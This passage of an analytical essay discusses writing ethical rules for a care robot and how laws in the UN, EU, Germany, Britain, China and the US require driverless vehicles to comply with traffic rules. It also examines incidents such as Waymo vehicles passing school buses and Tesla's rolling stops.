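De Sanctis and colleagues had their nine rules reviewed by four academics who had all published on SLEEC rules. One rule forbids the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. The researchers had listed it as protecting autonomy, and two reviewers agreed. Another argued that it only reflects a legal requirement, and the researchers changed the label accordingly.

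The label doesn't change what the robot does, but it matters when somebody revises the rule. If the rule only implements data-protection law, an engineer can relax it when the law changes, but if it protects the patient's autonomy, the patient's wishes should count whatever the law permits. Four specialists in the same method could not agree on the label, so a group that included patients, relatives and nurses would probably disagree about more.

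The proxy for autonomy in the ALMI rules also may not reflect what the user wants. A person who has just fallen may refuse help out of embarrassment or confusion, and ALMI's users have cognitive impairments. Another may agree only because a machine asked, or the robot may mishear the answer. A wish the user expressed calmly a month earlier, such as to have a daughter phoned before an ambulance, could be better evidence of what they want than what they say just after a fall. Calinescu and colleagues note that consent is a continuing process that may need renewing only after days or weeks, while a robot makes decisions in fractions of a second.

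They answer these objections partly by saying that a proxy is only a placeholder, which people can revise when it fails. They want a representative group of stakeholders, including users, to choose the principles and write the rules. They list disagreement between stakeholders as an unsolved problem and propose structured deliberation with agreed criteria for when to stop. If the group still cannot agree, they think the project should end, and they regard that as a good outcome. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), an extended version of the classical-logic paper, adds that the whole system still needs an ethical review.

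This is a convincing defence of writing the norms down. Anyone who reads R3' can see that a refusal counts for one minute and can object, which would be much harder if the robot had learned the same behaviour from examples. The defence is less convincing about whose norms the robot follows, because the method does not determine who belongs to the group or whose view prevails. A company that has already paid for a prototype also has a strong incentive to conclude that its stakeholders agree.

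Some disagreements do not need a common answer, because the robot can follow different rules for different users. De Sanctis and colleagues designed their software so that people can replace the rules without changing the rest of the robot. A care provider could ask each resident in advance what should happen after a fall, record the answer, and have the robot use it if the resident is too confused to decide. But one resident's preference cannot settle a norm that affects other people, such as whether the robot may film visitors.

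## Deployed vehicles and the laws that require proof

In a growing number of countries, makers of driverless vehicles must show that their vehicles obey traffic law. None of the main legal texts requires them to write traffic rules in a formal language. Most require a documented argument backed by tests, and leave the maker to decide what a vague rule means in metres and seconds.

### The UN regulation

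On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle standards voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems. It held two votes on the same set of rules, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One version, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose 62 parties recognise each other's approvals. The other falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes this version as a non-binding template, which each country may choose to turn into law.

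Regulation 185 is not yet binding. According to a notice issued on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it will be adopted and enter into force the same day unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object within six months. It should therefore apply from the end of January 2027.

The system must comply with traffic laws and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The maker argues this in a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the approval authority reviews. According to UN News (2026), the evidence on traffic rules must come from simulation, track tests and real-world trials. In session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.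 Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the draft has no single performance metric.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains that when a requirement is specific, the regulation often supplies the measurement and the threshold, so the maker can submit a table of tests with a pass or fail for each. When a requirement is general, the maker first has to argue what it covers. "Comply with traffic laws" is a general requirement, although it looks specific, because it covers hundreds of rules, many of them vague. A maker may submit proofs or monitoring results for formal rules but can apply without either.

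Draft guidance gives makers similar freedom. Under one proposal, compliance with the rules of the road is one of four ways to judge whether the tests cover enough situations, and none is sufficient alone (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Another lets makers choose how to define the competent and careful driver, with no approach presumed better than the others (summarised in a later set from GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Two makers could therefore use quite different safe distances and both obtain approval. In September 2026 the UK also pointed out that the regulation has no matching provision for assessing some of its requirements.

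Japan has also raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Such a model contains no explicit traffic rules for an inspector to check. Keeping all the traffic rules in one explicit place, as Althoff and colleagues propose, would therefore require a monitor outside the model.

Regulators have been more specific before. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, has a table of minimum following distances that a program can check directly. At 60 km/h, the minimum is 26.7 metres, a gap of 1.6 seconds.

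### Approval in the EU, Germany and Britain

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles. It requires the system to "comply with traffic rules of the country of operation". The manufacturer submits a file on how it validated the vehicle, including the vehicle's compliance with traffic rules. The file describes the scenarios and tools used, and the results with their uncertainty.

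The regulation also specifies what the vehicle must record, but the list is more useful for investigating crashes than for checking compliance with traffic rules. It covers collisions, emergency manoeuvres and failures, each with a position and a time accurate to within a second, but not the colour of a traffic light or the gap to the vehicle ahead. The vehicle must keep a record of a lane change only if a more serious event, such as a collision, follows within 30 seconds. If a vehicle runs a red light without hitting anything, the required data may therefore contain no record of it.

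The EU has gone further for one narrow use, cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets out tests for these cars, some of them under the heading "Compliance with traffic rules". In one test, a second vehicle drives past just as the automated car would leave its parking space, and the automated car must give way. In another, both vehicles reach a junction at about the same time. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, but the maker specifies the safety distance. Letting the maker choose this distance is tolerable at parking speeds, but on a motorway it would give makers a choice that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to make.

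Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The vehicle must be able to obey the traffic rules addressed to drivers. If it could continue only by breaking one, it must bring itself to a safe stop, and a human "technical supervisor" can then authorise a manoeuvre remotely. In principle, this settles the conflicts that planners handle by ranking rules, because the vehicle may not choose the least serious violation by itself. However, the vehicle may block the road while it waits for the supervisor.

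Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a vehicle to be authorised only if it can drive itself safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Ministers must publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for that driving.

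The British wording is more realistic than a promise of full compliance, and it leaves some room for cases the Law Commissions consulted on, such as mounting the pavement for an ambulance. But an acceptably low risk is a rate, so somebody has to count violations, and the 52 West Point programs showed how widely people's counts can differ even for a speed limit. An infraction is roughly anything that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a human driver did it, so the Highway Code's "should" rules matter only indirectly.

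### China and the United States

China has the nearest thing to an official set of checkable traffic rules. In September 2025 a research institute of its Ministry of Public Security presented a test method to a UN working party. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025), the method divides driving into 12 core tasks and has 398 evaluation criteria, which testers apply in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. China is using it in a pilot for cars that drive themselves in limited conditions and otherwise hand over to a person. An institute of the same ministry worked with Huawei on the digital rules of Wan and colleagues, so formal rules may well have influenced the criteria, but the criteria are written for testers and are not themselves formulas.

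China's legislature began considering a revised Road Traffic Safety Law in August 2026. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that when a violation occurs while the self-driving function is active, the maker or importer "shall be responsible for handling the violation". It is unclear whether this includes paying the fine. Global Times' *Chinese lawmakers review amendments to Road Traffic Safety Law* (2026) adds that makers would have to ensure road safety and that all autonomous vehicles would need liability insurance.

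The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving systems, so the duties come from the states. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, says in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that parties to the 1998 agreement are expected to start adopting the UN text or explain in writing why they cannot. The agency is also preparing voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on following the laws of several jurisdictions.

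California has required makers who deploy driverless cars to certify that the cars are designed to comply with the state's Vehicle Code and local rules, except where departing from those rules makes occupants or other road users safer. Until recently, police had nobody to ticket when such a car broke a traffic law. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped an empty Waymo robotaxi after an illegal U-turn but could not ticket it, because their citation forms were designed for human drivers. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the maker, which must report it to the state's motor vehicle department. The department can use these notices as a basis for restrictions or a suspension, though they carry no fine.

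| Law | Duty | Evidence | Who answers for a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Comply with traffic laws; match a competent and careful driver | Safety case, tests, monitoring in service | Left to national law |
| EU 2022/1426 | Comply with the traffic rules of the country | Maker's validation file, assessed by the authority | Left to national law |
| German Road Traffic Act | Obey drivers' rules; stop safely if continuing would break one | Technical documents and tests for the federal authority | Keeper is liable for damage; keeper, supervisor and maker have separate duties |
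| British Act of 2024 | Acceptably low risk of an infraction | Assessment with regard to the safety principles | Authorised self-driving entity |
| California | Designed to comply, with an exception for safety | Maker's certification and test results | Maker receives the notice |
| China's draft law | Meet conditions for using public roads | Pilot uses 398 test criteria | Maker or importer "handles" it |

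### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its vehicles stop beside a school bus, then drive around the front of it and away along its other side while the lights were still flashing. By late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December to update their software, but the district reported further cases, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

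Waymo had clearly taught its vehicles something about school buses, since the one in Atlanta stopped. Two formulas show what could have gone wrong:

```
G (lights_flashing → ¬passes_bus)
G (lights_flashing ∧ reaches_bus → F stopped)
```

The first is the law. The second treats the bus like a stop sign, where a driver stops once and then goes when the way is clear. The Atlanta vehicle satisfied the second and broke the first, so a wrongly encoded rule would explain its behaviour, but so would the correct rule with faulty input. Waymo said the vehicle could not see the lights or the bus's stop sign from where it was. The public record does not show which explanation is right, or whether all the Austin cases had the same cause.

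The 19 cases do not give a rate either. Nobody can compare Waymo's vehicles with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally, without knowing how many stopped school buses the vehicles met. Total mileage, which NHTSA noted had reached 100 million by July 2025 and was growing by about 2 million a week, makes 19 cases sound rare but does not supply that figure.

### Emergency scenes

San Francisco's fire department logged 55 cases of driverless cars interfering with its work in roughly the first seven months of 2023. The problem has continued, and the US Department of Transportation has since urged developers to fix it. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the department's view that a vehicle that cannot safely interact with first responders is "a danger to the general public".

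The rule that a police officer's instructions take priority is easy to encode, as in Prakken's Dutch example, but recognising those instructions is much harder. Examples in the UN's draft guidance include orders to pull over, move out of the way or avoid a particular road, which may come by siren, loudspeaker, written sign or light bar. The guidance lets makers rely on remote staff or allow the officer to drive the vehicle.

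Some of these cases are probably not perception failures. A vehicle that cannot make sense of a scene is generally supposed to stop, and under the EU regulation it should do so in the "safest possible place" given the surrounding traffic. If the software has no predicate for a fire engine that needs to get past, stopping in the lane may count as correct, and the fault would then lie in how the fallback rule was encoded. Fire crews record only what the vehicle did, so their logs cannot be used to distinguish encoding errors from perception failures.

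During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo vehicles stood waiting in the road because their requests to remote staff had piled up. The vehicles were designed to treat a junction with a dead traffic light as an all-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But they sometimes requested confirmation from staff before crossing. The rule and the vehicles' perception were both adequate, and the delays came from waiting for staff to respond.

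### Wrong-way driving and flooded roads

ABC13's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Waymo vehicle in Houston tried to enter a carpool lane in the wrong direction. Many of Houston's carpool lanes are reversible, so the lawful direction depends on the time of day. The software may have lacked the timetable, had an incorrect one or missed a sign, but the report does not identify the cause.

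In a clearer case from June 2024, police in Phoenix stopped a Waymo vehicle that had driven into the oncoming lane. Waymo blamed inconsistent signs at roadworks, which would mean the vehicle misperceived the situation. This is the company's own account, but a temporary layout that contradicts the map could plausibly cause a correct rule to be applied to wrong inputs.

In April 2026 a Waymo vehicle drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the company recalled about 3,500 vehicles. The failure looks most like a rule that was missing or too weak. Traffic codes give little guidance on what depth of water is unsafe to drive through. They mostly rely on the driver's general duty of care, which published encodings of traffic law tend to omit.

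The same report says Austin's public dashboard showed only one collision involving an autonomous vehicle in 2026 by early June. Passing a school bus without hitting anyone does not count as a collision, so a city that tracks only crashes could conclude that there was no problem. Texas now lets the public file complaints about autonomous vehicles, which should reveal some of the incidents that a crash count misses.

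### Rules broken on purpose

The best-documented deliberate violation comes from driver assistance. In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because a test version of its software could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla allowed this only when visibility was good, no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists were nearby, and every approaching road had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The rule could be checked and resembled what many drivers do, but it broke the law. A person was supervising the car, and drivers generally remain responsible for such systems, as they do under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). In a car with no driver, the choice to roll through the stop would be the manufacturer's alone.

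Parking is a milder case. Waymo's vehicles collected 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, worth about $65,000. Waymo said its vehicles sometimes stop briefly in a restricted space when the alternatives are to block a busy road or drop the passenger far away. Most participants in Stampf and colleagues' study wanted the car to obey a no-stopping zone in a similar situation. The tickets were easy to issue because a parking ticket goes to the vehicle rather than the driver.

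Deliberate violations are the easiest to classify, because the company can say what it intended. For most other incidents, only the maker has the evidence that would identify the cause. The UN's draft guidance would require a root cause analysis of any collision during a maker's real-world tests. That requirement could be extended to serious violations without a collision, with makers publishing whether the rule, the perception system or a remote worker was at fault. This would take little extra work and would show regulators which rules need better encoding.

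### Whether governments should publish machine-readable rules

At present each maker interprets traffic law separately and mostly in private. A government could publish an official digital version. All makers would then use the same interpretation, smaller companies would not have to pay for their own legal analysis, and an amendment could reach every vehicle on the day it took effect. Somebody with the authority to set the thresholds would also be the one choosing them. The people writing the digital version would find gaps in the law before a crash revealed them, as DeYoung and colleagues found a loophole in American privacy law when they encoded it.

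There are good arguments against official formulas. A mistake in one would misdirect every vehicle at once, and makers could defend harmful behaviour by pointing out that it satisfied the formula. If the formula and the statute disagreed, a court would have to decide which prevailed. Fixed numbers would remove flexibility that legislators sometimes want, and each condition added for ice or fog would bring back some of the complexity that a vague word avoids. The UN group that will revise the new regulation has to keep its proposals "performance based and technology neutral", so it is unlikely to make a rule language compulsory.

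Official projects so far have mostly dealt with where rules apply, which is easier than defining what they mean. Britain is building a national service for digital traffic regulation orders, the local orders that set speed limits, one-way streets and parking restrictions, and the Automated Vehicles Act lets ministers require councils to supply the data. EU rules likewise require many road authorities to share machine-readable data on speed limits and other restrictions. Such data would help with Glatzki's local rules and perhaps with a reversible lane in Houston, but it doesn't define "cutting in". California goes a little further in emergencies. Officials there can electronically order manufacturers to keep vehicles out of an area, and the fleet has two minutes to respond.

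Outside traffic law, New South Wales published a coded version of its Community Gaming Regulation 2020, which covers raffles and similar games, alongside the ordinary text. These rules are more like the Nationality Act than the Highway Code, and nobody has to apply them in fast-moving traffic.

Governments should publish the local data now, since it doesn't replace anyone's judgement and its errors are easy to correct. For the rules that cause most of the trouble, official test cases look more promising than official formulas. A regulator could publish a few hundred recorded or simulated situations with the lawful response to each, such as the school bus whose lights are hidden from one side, the second parked van, and the ambulance behind a car at a red light. Makers could use any technology to pass the tests, including an end-to-end model that contains no rules, and lawyers could dispute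 a case without reading formal logic. China's 398 criteria go some way towards this. Some of the cases would have to stay secret, or makers would tune their vehicles to pass them.

A few numbers should also have official status, especially the response times and braking values used to calculate a safe distance. Regulation 157 already has a table of such numbers. A manufacturer that followed the table could be presumed to comply, but a court could still find that the distance was too short in a particular case.
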